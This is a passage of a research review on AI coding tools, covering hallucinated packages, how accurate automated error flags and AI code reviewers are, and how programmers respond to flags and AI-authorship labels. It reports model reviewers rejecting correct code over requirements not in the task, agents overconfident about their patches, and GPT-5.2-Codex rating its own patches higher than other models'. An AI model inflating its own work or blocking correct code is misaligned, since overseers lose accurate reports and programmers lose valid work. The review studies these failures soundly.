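In the checked sample, r is 42/45, or 93%, and f is 5/93, or about 5%. With these values, a true rate of 54% would appear as about 53%, because the two kinds of mistake almost cancel, but a true rate of 1% would appear as about 6%. This judge is accurate enough for impossible requests but not for ordinary package prompts, where rates are a few per cent and a registry lookup works better. For the same reason, the 5% hallucination rate on the controls is very uncertain.

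Fan and colleagues' coding results depend on a judge that nobody has checked on code. Their method agreed with human reviewers on 86 to 97% of decisions about research and legal answers, but for code they used GPT-5-mini with web search and a different procedure. The judge could label a real function as invented if it can't find the documentation, which is most likely for rarely used libraries. This would make models look worse in Elixir and Scala than they are. It should affect GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 about equally, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the individual rates.

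### Why these rates are so much higher

In 2026, 2 to 3% of models' answers to ordinary prompts contained an invented package. Most of the rates in this section are more than ten times as high. Three of the tests included DeepSeek V3.2, so its results show how much the rate depends on the request.

| Request | What counts | DeepSeek V3.2's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming requests (Churilov) | Invented packages | 2.7% |
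| Possible requests used as controls (Dasu and colleagues) | Any hallucination | 0% |
| All 270 trap requests (Dasu and colleagues) | Any hallucination | 53% |
| Fictional npm packages and Rust crates (Dasu and colleagues) | Any hallucination | 100% |
| Unusual libraries in four languages, without reasoning (Fan and colleagues) | Invented packages, functions or arguments | 67.8% |

With an ordinary request, a model can choose a popular package it has seen thousands of times, and it hallucinates only if it makes up a name. When the request already contains a fictional name, the model hallucinates unless it detects that the name is false. The hallucination rate for ordinary requests applies to programmers who describe what they need and let the model choose the tools, while the higher rate applies to those who misremember a name, copy it from another assistant's wrong answer or pass on a demand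 that can't be met.

Fan and colleagues' rates are high mainly because the subjects are obscure and a single invented detail makes the whole answer count as a hallucination. If an answer contains 30 function calls and each independently has a 1% chance of being invented, 26% of answers will contain at least one invented call. Fan and colleagues' rates are the most relevant to a programmer exploring unfamiliar libraries, while Mohammed and colleagues' rates are more useful to someone trying to understand existing code.

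The overall hallucination rate a user sees depends on their mix of requests. Suppose a model hallucinates on 3% of ordinary requests and 50% of impossible ones. If one request in 100 is impossible, the overall rate is about 3.5%. At one in 20, the rate rises to over 5%, and nearly half of the hallucinations come from impossible requests. None of these studies measured how often programmers make impossible requests.

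## 2024 to 2026: How accurate automated error flags are

Error flags are meant to mark which pieces of code are wrong, which a programmer can't learn from an overall error rate. Flags can come from lookups, compilers, static analysers, the model's own confidence, or a second model that reviews the code.

Automated error flags can miss wrong code or mark correct code as wrong. A tool that flagged all code would catch every error, but it wouldn't help users tell wrong code from correct code. The share of wrong code a tool catches therefore means little without its false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct code it flags.

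### What a flag means when mistakes are rare

Suppose a flag catches 80% of wrong outputs and wrongly marks 10% of correct ones. If w is the share of outputs that are wrong, then:

share of flags that are right = 0.8w / (0.8w + 0.1(1 − w))

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs from a weaker and a stronger model.

| Outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Flags that are right | Unflagged outputs that are wrong |
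|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 320 | 60 | 84% | 13% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1% |

The same flag is right less often as models improve, because there is more correct code to mark by mistake. If it still caught 80% of the stronger model's mistakes, it could mark no more than about 0.8% of the correct outputs if it were to be right 84% of the time. It might also catch a smaller share of the mistakes, since those that remain in a better model's code are probably harder to spot.

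### Lookups, compilers and static analysers

Registry lookups and compilers rarely raise false alarms, except over Python import names, but they catch only names that don't exist and code that breaks the rules of the language. They can miss even an invented method, because Python doesn't check most method names until the program runs, and the tests may never reach the line that calls it.

A registry lookup also misses an invented package name once someone has registered it. Spracklen and colleagues therefore consider a list of well-known packages a better check than the full registry, though the list would need to be kept up to date. It would also flag real packages that few people use.

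Static analysers can find flaws in code that runs normally, such as a database query that includes a visitor's text. But they need a rule for each kind of flaw, and no general rule can determine which column of a table a program should add up. They also raise false alarms when they miss an earlier check that makes the code safe.

### Token probabilities and calibration error

A model's confidence could in principle reveal any kind of mistake. One measure of confidence is the average probability the model assigned to the tokens it generated. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) describes a line that GPT-3.5 wrote for a function that clears a list of jobs. The line was wrong, even though its average token probability was 91%.

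Among thousands of completed lines, only 52% of those with an average probability above 90% passed their tests. About a third of all GPT-3.5 lines passed, so a high probability was somewhat informative, but treating it as the chance that a line was correct would have been badly misleading.

Expected calibration error measures how far confidence differs from accuracy. Researchers group outputs by confidence and find the gap between each group's average confidence and the share of its outputs that are correct. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

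For example, suppose a tool rates 100 programs. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 90%, and 45 of those (75%) are correct. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 60%, and 20 of those (50%) are correct. The gaps are 15 and 10 percentage points, so:

calibration error = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13

A tool can have a low calibration error and still be useless for flagging errors. In this example, 65 of the 100 programs are correct, so a tool that gave every program a confidence of 65% would have a calibration error of zero, but its scores wouldn't distinguish the wrong programs from the correct ones.

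Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates correct programs from wrong ones. A common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct program gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The tool in the example scores about 63%.

Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Codex and an open model on completing lines of code, writing functions and repairing bugs. Calibration errors for token probabilities ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. Almost no measure of confidence, including the models' own estimates, predicted success better than assuming the average success rate for every output.

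They then rescaled the confidence values, using outputs they had already tested to measure how often outputs at each confidence level were correct. The average calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.03, but some of this improvement didn't make the values better at distinguishing correct outputs from incorrect ones. If the confidence values carry no information, rescaling lowers the error by moving every value to the average success rate, as with the tool that always gives 65%.

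Rescaling made token probabilities modestly useful where they carried information. The rescaled probabilities scored 0.07 to 0.09 for line completion and at most 0.15 for writing functions, where 0 is no better than always giving the average and 1 is perfect. But rescaling fitted to line completion scored an average of −1.28 on writing functions. A company using this kind of flag would need tested examples of its own type of work.

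Developers of commercial agents don't always reveal token probabilities. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. A small separate model reads the agent's text, and the small model's token probabilities help predict whether the agent's next action will run without an error. On two benchmarks, checking each action this way beforehand cut the share of actions that failed by 6 to 8 percentage points and token costs by 14 to 19%. Running the code would have exposed these failures anyway, so the method saves time and money but doesn't find code that runs and gives a wrong answer.

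### Agreement between several attempts

A model often writes similar programs each time it attempts a task it can solve, and more varied ones when it can't. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Showing LLM-Generated Code Selectively Based on Confidence of LLMs*, used this pattern to build HonestCoder, which works in four steps:

1. The model writes 20 programs for the same request.
2. HonestCoder compares every pair by wording, syntax, the flow of data between variables, and a numerical representation of the code's meaning.
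3. It uses the average similarity as its confidence score.
4. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the user sees the programs. Otherwise, the user sees a message that the tool can't solve the request.

On Python and Java tasks with four small open models, HonestCoder's AUROC was 64 to 74%. Average token probabilities scored 52 to 59%, and asking the model whether its code was correct scored 49 to 56%. HonestCoder was clearly better than either, but far from reliable. It reduced the number of wrong programs shown, but also hid some correct ones.

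The score predicts whether at least one of five attempts will pass, so it is a better guide to whether the model can handle the request than to whether a particular program is correct. It also can't detect mistakes that the model repeats in every attempt, which include many invented package names. Running the extra attempts in parallel adds only about 0.4 seconds, but the model still has to write 20 programs instead of one.

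### Asking the model

Asking a model to check its own answer is simpler and cheaper. Spracklen and colleagues took real and invented package names from models' earlier answers and asked the models whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and a DeepSeek model were right about more than 75% of the names they had produced. CodeLlama did worse because it called most names valid.

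GPT-4 Turbo did best, catching 89% of the invented names, and 89% of its warnings were right. But the share of warnings that are right depends on how many of the tested names are invented. In ordinary use, fewer than 4% of the Python packages GPT-4 Turbo named were invented. If it caught 89% of those and wrongly flagged 11% of the real ones, only about 23% of its warnings would be right, and a registry lookup would do much better.

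Models do worse when judging a whole program. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, collected 36,000 programs from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next. They asked each model how likely its code was to be secure, then tested the code with real attacks. The calibration errors of these estimates were 0.25 to 0.46, almost entirely because of overconfidence. Token probabilities had a calibration error of about 0.80 for the two models that provided them. Depending on the model, 18 to 38% of all programs were insecure even though the model had rated them at least 80% likely to be secure.

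The question's wording probably exaggerated the overconfidence. The researchers told the model to assume the code passed its functional tests, but they counted a program as secure only if it actually passed them. A model could therefore answer correctly about a broken program and still look overconfident. Calibration improved when the researchers left out programs that didn't work. Calibration was much worse on fixes to real repositories, with errors of about 0.70 to 0.73.

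*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models were also overconfident about their own work. Agents attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A separate agent running on the same model then read each patch and the project's files, without running tests, and estimated the chance that the patch was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Patches that passed | AUROC | AUROC when told to find bugs |
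|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% | 64% |

Some of the failures may be due to flawed tasks, since OpenAI later judged 27 to 34% of the benchmark's public tasks to be broken. But even if the agents had solved every broken task correctly and the tests had rejected all those solutions, Gemini's average estimate would still be more than 20 points too high.

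Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered its estimates of a patch's chance of success. In an ordinary review, it gave an 85% chance to a patch that added a field to a search but ultimately failed. When told to look for bugs, it noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out of the results, and estimated a 25% chance.

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad patches by about the same amount, so it improved calibration without making the flag better at distinguishing good patches from bad ones. For the other two models, estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, but the differences could be due to chance.

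Using a reviewer from another developer may not solve the problem. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than those from other models, and Gemini also rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher than its own, by 19 points.

### Models trained or prompted to review code

A reviewer can also describe the mistake, which gives the programmer something to check. In 2024, OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to do this. Contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT, recorded what they had changed, and rated different critiques of the altered code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). In training, OpenAI then rewarded CriticGPT for critiques like the ones the contractors preferred.

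CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of ChatGPT's own mistakes to human ones 63% of the time. Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more trivial complaints and invented bugs. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, they caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

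All the programs in these tests had known bugs, so the results can't show how often CriticGPT would reject a correct program. *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?* (Mhatre, Nader and colleagues, 2025) also tested only faulty code. The three models it tested found beginners' bugs reliably but did worse on complex security flaws and large projects.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also tested models on correct programs and found that the models rejected many of them. Sometimes the models relied on requirements that weren't in the task, treated slow code as wrong, or raised unnecessary concerns about rounding.

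*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. With the original scoring, the new models rejected 20.3% of the supposedly correct programs when they also had to explain and fix any problem, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original study.

Many of those rejections were justified. The original study's code for checking one set of programs never ran the tests, and 79 programs that passed Farrag's first audit also turned out to be faulty. After these corrections, the results were:

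| Task for the reviewer | Wrong programs caught | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Give a verdict only | 99.0% | 3.7% |
| Give a verdict, explain it and suggest a fix | 99.2% | 5.9% |

If 5% of programs were wrong, about 58% of the verdict-only rejections would be right, compared with 30% for the flag in the earlier example. Asking for an explanation and a fix would lower this share to about 47%, but it gives the programmer more information. When the reviewers correctly rejected a program, 93% of their fixes passed the tests. For example, Claude Haiku traced a faulty function for finding the greatest common divisor, showed that it would keep calling itself with the same values, and corrected it.

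These are the best results for any flag covered here that can detect general coding mistakes, but they come from short programs in public benchmarks that the models may have seen in training. The final search for hidden faults covered only programs that a reviewer had rejected, so a faulty program that every reviewer accepted could still count as correct. The true share of missed bugs may therefore be higher than 1%.

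False-alarm rates also vary widely between models. Farrag cites RTLReview-Bench, which tested 12 current models on Verilog chip designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected anywhere from 2% to 59% of the correct ones.

### Reviews of real code changes

Reviewing a change to a large project is harder, because the bug may depend on code in other files. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each contained a bug that people later found, half of them before the change was merged and half afterwards. The agents reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug, and ranked their comments by severity.

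Claude Opus 5 identified the known bug in its top five comments 72% of the time, compared with 48% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model five months earlier. The table averages the results for bugs found before and after merging.

| Model | Comments per review | Bug found in first comment | Bug found in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 37% | 57% |
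| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42% | 72% |

Part of the improvement came from Claude Opus 5 writing more comments. It wrote nearly three times as many as Claude Opus 4.6, but its first comment identified the known bug only 6 percentage points more often. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the other comments were false alarms, so it isn't clear whether a typical comment became more reliable.

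Agents did better when the bug was visible in the changed lines. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 tasks from two large company repositories, where fewer bugs were visible in those lines.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found lower detection rates. It tested systems on 174 bug-introducing pull requests from SWE-bench Verified, and the best systems found about a third of the bugs. The rates seem to be lower mainly because it tested older models. In both studies, GPT-5-mini found 33 to 34% of the bugs that people had discovered after merging.

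Pereira and colleagues also used language models to judge whether each comment was useful. Google's Gemini Code Assist did well, with 78% of its comments judged useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team that asked developers only whether the comments were helpful could easily overlook how many bugs the tool missed.

The remaining 22% isn't a false-alarm rate for correct code, because every change in the test contained a bug and suggestions about style could count as useful. The judges also disagreed about how many comments were useful, though they mostly agreed on which systems did better.

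False alarms are hard to measure in real projects because nobody has a complete list of the bugs. A comment that doesn't match a known bug could be wrong, or it could point to a real bug that people had missed. To tell the difference, experts would have to check every comment, including those on changes with no known bugs.

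## 2025 to 2026: How programmers respond to flags, labels and explanations

Early Copilot users decided whether to keep a few lines of code, but people who work with agents often have to review a finished change to many files. They also have less information than when they review a colleague's code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Plausible Is Not Enough* that a reviewer of human work usually knows who wrote it, can consider that person's record and can ask why a line is there. An agent's change may look sensible and pass its tests, but the person who submitted it may not understand it. Flags, labels and explanations could supply some of the missing information, but they are useful only if they help people make better decisions.

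### Judging correct and incorrect assertions

Reviewing can be made easier by having people check short statements of what the code should do instead of the code itself. One such statement is an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition is false, for example if a list that should be sorted isn't. If the assertions are right, the computer can check the code against them. But a language model may write the assertions too, so someone has to notice when they are wrong.

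*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programmers can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. The researchers recruited 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, and asked each to judge ten assertions. The assertions, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written for an earlier study, described the results of 26 short functions from HumanEval. For each function, the researchers chose one correct assertion and one that would reject some correct results. Participants could see the function and its description, and the researchers told them to assume that the function worked.

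One function returns the values that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The wrong assertion compares the result with a list that can still contain duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion compares it with [1, 1] and stops the program. Of the people who saw this assertion, 10% realised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

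That was the most extreme case. Overall, participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. By the measure of calibrated trust used earlier, that is a difference of 23 points, so they could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones, but not well.

Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not the assertion was correct, and whether or not they judged it correctly. They took 97 seconds on average to accept a wrong assertion and 123 seconds to recognise one as wrong. The researchers found no evidence that experienced programmers did better.

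Half the assertions in the experiment were wrong, far more than a good model would produce today. If only 100 out of 1,000 were wrong and people judged them as accurately as they did in the experiment, they would accept 665 of the 900 correct assertions and 51 of the 100 wrong ones. About 7% of the accepted assertions would be wrong, compared with 10% without any review, but the reviewers would have rejected 235 correct ones. People might also become less watchful when mistakes are rarer.

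The results varied a lot between functions. For one that matches brackets, people caught 82% of the wrong assertions but accepted only 18% of the correct ones. Each assertion had only about 14 judges on average, so these figures are rough. The functions were also short. Kaufman and colleagues expect people to have more trouble with complex code, but they didn't test this. Mistakes by newer models may also be easier or harder to recognise.

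### What the explanations added

Most of the assertions had a plain-English comment describing what they checked. To test whether the comments helped, Kaufman and colleagues varied their quality. A comment could match its assertion exactly, omit a condition, add a condition, or omit one and add another. A fifth version had no comment.

Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exact. People took about 20 seconds longer with an exact comment than with none.

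Incomplete comments may have made people's judgments less accurate. One such comment said that the result was sorted and contained values from both lists, but omitted the condition that each value should appear only once. People were right 54% of the time with incomplete comments and 63% with no comment, but with roughly 140 judgments in each group, that difference could be chance. The researchers did find a significant difference between incomplete and exact comments (p = 0.037), though they did not adjust for making several comparisons. There is better evidence that incomplete comments affected confidence, which rose from 3.99 without a comment to 4.25 with an incomplete one (p = 0.005).

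These comments only restated the assertion. If the assertion is wrong, even an accurate comment describes the wrong check, and the reader still has to compare it with what the function should do. The result therefore doesn't show that a comment from a reviewing model, such as "this fails when the list contains duplicates", would be equally useless.

A follow-up with ten more programmers suggests that a concrete example could help. They talked through their reasoning on 50 judgments and got 11 wrong. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided an assertion was wrong, they worked through an input on which it would fail, but usually only after something else had made them suspicious. In 12 cases they relied at least partly on a feeling that the assertion looked right or wrong, and they were wrong in seven of them.

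### Highlights that come with an alternative

A tool can also give programmers a way to act on what it flags. *HiLDe* describes a completion tool of the same name that highlights important choices in the model's code and shows the model's alternatives to them.

The tool uses two language models and works in four steps:

1. The first model writes a completion and records the most probable alternatives for each token.
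2. It continues each alternative to the end of the line, so that the programmer can see what the code would look like.
3. A second, smaller model explains how each alternative differs and rates how much the difference matters.
4. The tool highlights places where the first model was uncertain and at least one alternative would make a significant difference.

The third step is meant to fix the problem that Vasconcelos and colleagues found with token probabilities. The second model rates harmless differences, such as a different variable name, as minor, and the tool leaves most of them unmarked. The tool can also mark a choice that the code-generating model gave a fairly high probability, if another option would make the code behave very differently.

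For example, suppose the model writes code that stores passwords with SHA-256, which is so fast that an attacker can try huge numbers of guesses. The tool highlights the method's name. Clicking on it shows alternatives, including `scrypt`, with a note that guessing then takes much more computing power. If the programmer chooses `scrypt`, the first model rewrites the rest of the code to fit.

The researchers tested the tool on 18 people, 16 of them students. Each person did two programming tasks with it and two with an ordinary assistant that ran on the same model. The ordinary assistant also offered alternatives, but it showed them as up to five complete versions of the code, without highlights or explanations. The researchers chose tasks that tended to produce insecure code and didn't tell participants to focus on security.

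| Average | With highlights and explained alternatives | With complete alternatives only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in the finished code | 2.67 | 3.89 | 0.01 |
| Seconds before accepting a suggestion | 76 | 36 | below 0.001 |
| Seconds to finish a task | 515 | 396 | 0.053 |
| Confidence in the solution | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Trust in AI-generated code | 3.39 | 3.72 | 0.02 |

Participants left 31% fewer vulnerabilities in their code when they used the highlighting tool. They intentionally replaced insecure code 42 times in total, and 71% of those replacements were made with the tool. Tasks took about 30% longer with it, although that difference was just short of statistical significance.

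The source for the last row contradicts itself. The text says people trusted AI-generated code significantly more after using the highlighting tool, but the printed averages show they trusted it less. Either the text or the averages must be reversed. Lower trust would make sense, because the tool keeps showing people that the model's first choice wasn't the best one.

These highlights came with alternatives and had a measurable benefit, while the probability highlights that Vasconcelos and colleagues tested had none. The alternatives may explain the difference, but so may the way the tool chose its highlights or its explanations, which often mentioned security. An experiment with the same highlights, with and without the alternatives, would be needed to test whether a flag works better when it offers an action as well as a warning.

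Participants' use of the ordinary assistant provides some evidence that offering alternatives isn't enough to make code secure. One participant looked through the assistant's versions, some of which were secure, and still chose an insecure one. Another picked a safer function without knowing what made it safer. Several people assumed that a pattern was standard practice because it kept appearing in the alternatives. The assistant had repeated the same insecure password method, and every solution written with the assistant stored passwords insecurely.

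Offering a fix can also stop people from looking for a better one. In a task about keeping file access inside one folder, people often accepted an alternative that blocked paths containing `..` but not symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations. Nobody using the highlighting tool fixed that problem, but one person using the ordinary assistant did after reading the documentation. This is a single case, but some of Vasconcelos and colleagues' participants similarly deleted a highlighted character and missed the remaining bug.

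The experiment measured only the flaws in the finished code, not how often people replaced code that was already fine, so it can't show whether their trust was calibrated. The tasks were designed to produce insecure code, so someone who distrusted every suggestion would also have done well.

Neither this experiment nor the one on assertions varied how often an error flag was right, or gave participants the model's measured error rate. When most of the code is correct, even a fairly good flag can produce mostly false alarms, and people who learn this may start to ignore the warnings. An experiment could test this by showing groups the same code with flags of different accuracy, then comparing how much correct and wrong code each group accepted.

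### Labels that mark code as AI-written

A label marking code as AI-written is a much cruder signal than an error flag. It applies equally to an agent's correct code and its mistakes, so reviewers can't use it to decide which lines to doubt. At best, it could lead them to do the right amount of checking on AI-written code as a whole.

People may need a label to know that code is machine-generated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 participants couldn't reliably recognise such code. According to Rahman and colleagues, telling people where the code came from increased some kinds of checking and improved their performance.

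*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) separated the effect of the label from the quality of the code. The researchers asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files while a camera tracked their eyes. Humans had written all the code before Copilot and ChatGPT came out, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI. Some participants saw a section with the label, and others saw the same section without it.

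People looked at labelled code for longer, and the difference was larger for code that took more time to understand. The label added almost no time on very short sections, but about 15 seconds, or 60%, on one 25-line section.

Khojah and colleagues also measured how far people's eyes jumped between points on the screen, since longer jumps suggest skimming rather than careful, line-by-line reading. The label had no clear effect on these distances, although many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. The researchers concluded that people spent more time on the labelled code without reviewing it in more detail.

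That conclusion depends on treating the length of eye movements as a measure of thoroughness. Someone who reads a difficult line twice may be checking it more carefully, even if their eyes move the same distance each time. The researchers put mistakes into the files but didn't measure whether people found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time was useful.

Besides the warning, the label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and coloured highlighting marked the whole section. Fourteen participants said they had used the prompt, some to understand the code and others to check whether the code matched it. Part of the extra time could come from that comparison rather than from distrust of AI.

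Labels affected people's choices in another experiment. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, analysed the answers of 79 master's students and 14 professionals. Each person saw four real security flaws in Java programs, with two possible patches for each, and chose the better patch. The researchers then falsely told them that a human had written one patch and a language model the other, and let them choose again. GPT-4o had written one and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other.

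| Claimed author of the patch the person had chosen | Students' choices that changed | Professionals' choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 10 of 158 (6%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| A language model | 30 of 158 (19%) | 2 of 28 (7%) |

Across all participants, people abandoned the patch they had chosen 17% of the time when they believed a language model had written it, and 6% of the time otherwise. In more than 70% of the answers explaining their final decision, they didn't mention who had written the patch.

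The sample of 14 professionals is too small to establish that they were less biased than the students. Their difference was zero, with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 13.5 points if each decision is treated as independent. The students' difference of 12.7 points falls just inside that interval.

Iannone and colleagues' design probably made the label more influential than it would be in ordinary work. The students were invited to reconsider immediately after learning who wrote a patch, which strongly hinted that the author mattered. The experiment shows that the students were biased against AI-written patches, but not whether the bias made their decisions worse. Both patches in each pair had passed the relevant tests, and the researchers didn't score whether switching led to a better choice.

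Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of calibrated trust in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. They had 385 participants review a code change and accept or reject a suggested revision. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI, and how complex the code was. This let them count both over-reliance (accepting incorrect revisions) and under-reliance (rejecting correct ones).

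The label had no statistically supported effect on either, but people accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was harder to understand. They seem to have relied more on the suggestions when they were less able to check them. Agents now make larger changes than completion tools did, so this reliance could be a bigger practical problem than whether people know an AI wrote the code.

The findings of these label experiments can all be true. A label can make people look longer, or reconsider a choice between two acceptable patches, without helping them tell correct code from incorrect code. Failing to find an effect on decisions doesn't prove there is none, especially for kinds of work that Singh and colleagues didn't test.

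### What reviewers want before approving a change

Reviewers say they treat AI-written changes differently. In October 2026, Rahman and colleagues reported a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, of whom 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about changes written mainly by humans and mainly by AI.

| Answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
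|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| **What usually counts as enough evidence** | | |
| Being able to reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| An explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| **What they do if part of the change remains uncertain** | | |
| Block it until someone resolves the uncertainty | 19.4% | 43.9% |
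| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve it and record the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |

The share of reviewers who said they run or inspect tests to verify difficult logic was 52% for human-written changes and 65% for AI-written ones. But they were less willing to treat passing tests as sufficient for AI-written changes. Some respondents mentioned superficial AI-generated tests. If an agent misinterprets the task, its tests may contain the same error as its code.

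Instead, they wanted to work through the critical cases themselves. This is close to what Kaufman and colleagues asked programmers to do with short functions. Those programmers missed half of the wrong assertions and felt just as confident then as when they were right. A reviewer who knows the project may do better, though a large change also has more cases to think through.

Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 41% mentioned the agent's lack of knowledge about the project. An agent might solve the stated problem but duplicate an existing component or break an unwritten rule. Thirty percent were concerned that nobody could properly explain or take responsibility for the code, about 29% mentioned code that looked right but wasn't, and 27% mentioned the size of the changes.

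For the same reason, the expertise of the person who had prompted the agent influenced the initial trust of more respondents (58%) than the AI tool's reputation did (32%). Reviewers wanted someone who understood the change and could answer questions about it, which an error flag on particular lines wouldn't provide.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also found that reviewers were less willing to accept a change that had passed automated checks if an AI had written it rather than a human. Reviewers rated how willing they were to accept the change without asking for more explanation, and the difference appeared for all eight kinds of change in the survey.

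The largest drop was for refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. For refactoring, 146 people rated the AI-written change lower and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, 81 rated it lower and 39 higher. These differences probably exaggerate the effect of AI authorship, because the question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation.

Stricter standards wouldn't necessarily calibrate trust, since they can also delay good code. Neither survey compared people's answers with the quality of the changes they had reviewed, so it isn't clear how much of the extra caution goes to changes that need it.

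### Stated distrust and actual checking

Programmers may review AI-written code less strictly than the surveys suggest. Rahman and colleagues cite repository research showing that many agent-written pull requests receive no human review. When people do get involved, they often guide the agent instead of inspecting its code independently. Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of about 279,000 review conversations, which found that AI-written code went through more rounds of human review than human-written code.

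These findings are compatible if some changes receive a lot of attention and others receive none. The survey respondents might also be more careful than average, because people with strong opinions about AI-written code had more reason to take part. Either way, a reviewer saying they would block an uncertain change isn't evidence that they have done so.

In a 2025 trial, METR measured how long experienced open-source developers took to complete tasks with and without AI tools. They took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR didn't measure mistakes, so the trial doesn't show whether AI made the code worse. But if developers can misjudge how long their work took, they may also misjudge how carefully they checked it.

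Familiarity with AI-written code doesn't seem to remove the distrust. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, the typical respondent rated AI-written changes one point lower on a five-point trust scale, whatever their level of experience. The gap was slightly smaller among people who had reviewed more such changes, but the correlation was weak (−0.13) and disappeared when the researchers compared groups with different amounts of exposure.

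A single survey can't show whether trust changed as people gained experience. People who already trusted AI may have chosen to review more of its code, while those who had bad experiences may have stopped. Researchers would need to follow the same reviewers over time. They would also need to check the code those reviewers accepted and rejected, because people could get better at deciding which code to keep while their trust stayed the same or fell.
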